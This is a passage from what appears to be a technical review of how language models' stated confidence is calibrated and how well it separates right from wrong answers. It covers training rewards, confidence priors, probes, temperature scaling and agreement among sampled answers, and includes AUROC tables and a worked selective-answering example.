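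Discrimination carried over better to easier tests. The model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and two sets of mathematics problems, but 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the model got only 45% right on one of the mathematics sets. Lucky guesses may also lower AUROC on GPQA, since confidence can't distinguish a right guess among four options from a wrong one.

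The hard-easy effect also remained. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 91% of questions right but had a calibration error of 30%, nearly all of which must have been underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right and had a calibration error of 34%, mostly from overconfidence. Training had moved the model's confidence towards the middle, and the model still didn't adjust its confidence enough for difficulty.

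In these experiments, the model wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence as a percentage. The analysis helped, but the calibration reward helped more. The model trained with that reward had a calibration error on HotpotQA of 3% with the analysis and 9% without it. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 37% to 34%.

### Why the reward may not improve discrimination

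In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the combined reward. Calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't rise. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They trace this to the percentages models state before training. The three models they examined gave less than 50% confidence on fewer than one response in twenty, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, so it rarely reinforces a low percentage. The model can reduce its average error by shifting between a few high values without learning which answers deserve a low one.

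Their remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each training question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the answers are right, the target is 65% for a right answer and 15% for a wrong one, and the average target is still 30%. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target, and learns reasoning only from the right answers.

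Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination across five reinforcement-learning methods and 16 benchmarks, while accuracy remained comparable. The benchmarks covered general reasoning as well as mathematics, so some of the improvement carried over to other subjects.

Supervised training that targets only the decision to answer can make a model worse at solving problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they could solve it or should pass it to a stronger system. Models trained on labels alone kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance and generally made the most accurate predictions, though these were less reliable on science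 questions than on mathematics.

### Correcting confidence without changing the model

The easiest fix is to recalibrate a model's confidence using some graded answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4.1 on a visual task. Temperature scaling cut the model's average confidence from 97% to 53%, close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error from 44% to 16%. AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, well within the margin of error, so the rescaled confidence was no better at identifying errors.

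Very few graded answers may be enough to choose the confidence level below which a model should abstain. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used only 20 to improve chat models' scores when each error lost one or two points. Across the 14 models they studied, more accurate models were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but were no better calibrated. However, the questions were much easier than GPQA's.

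A correction fitted on easy questions can worsen calibration on hard ones. For example, o3 was underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on HLE, so a correction fitted on GSM8K would raise its confidence on HLE, where it is already too high. The marked sample used to fit the correction should therefore contain questions as hard as those the model will face.

Probes, simple classifiers like those Kumaran trained on Gemma 4's internal activity, can also improve discrimination. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared using probes with training models to abstain. They trained models only to answer accurately, then used a probe to decide which answers to release. At the same coverage, the average error rate among released answers was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three kinds of abstention training.

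The researchers also found that abstention training had seemed effective because the trained model answered better. With one such method, 84.3% of the answers withheld would have been wrong. An external check of whether repeated answers agreed in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a newly fitted probe still worked well. These tests used factual questions, so the same advantage may not hold on GPQA or HLE.

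### Combining several answers

Agreement between a model's repeated answers can separate correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence percentage it states, even when the two have similar calibration error. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of about 4% for each, but the discrimination term of the Brier score was more than twice as large for agreement.

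In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond. Combining agreement among sampled answers with average stated confidence, weighted equally, worked better than using either alone.

| Signal | Answers per question | AUROC on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 |
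| Agreement | 8 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.80 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.82 |

A second answer gives most of the improvement, and six more add only about 0.02. Agreement alone was weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it answered briefly, perhaps because a long attempt already covers several alternatives.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that stated confidence on GPQA had an AUROC of 0.63 for a Gemini model and 0.58 for a Claude model, both below the 0.75 starting point.

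These differences matter when a model is allowed to decline questions. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and gives only the 50 answers it is most confident in. The table shows estimated results, assuming bell-shaped distributions of confidence.

| AUROC | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Selective accuracy | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
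| No answers withheld | 60 | 40 | 60% | −60 |
| 0.55 | 32 | 18 | 63% | −23 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 11 | 78% | +5 |
| 0.82 | 41 | 9 | 83% | +16 |

By abstaining, the model withholds 28 right answers and 22 wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 19 right and 31 wrong at 0.82.
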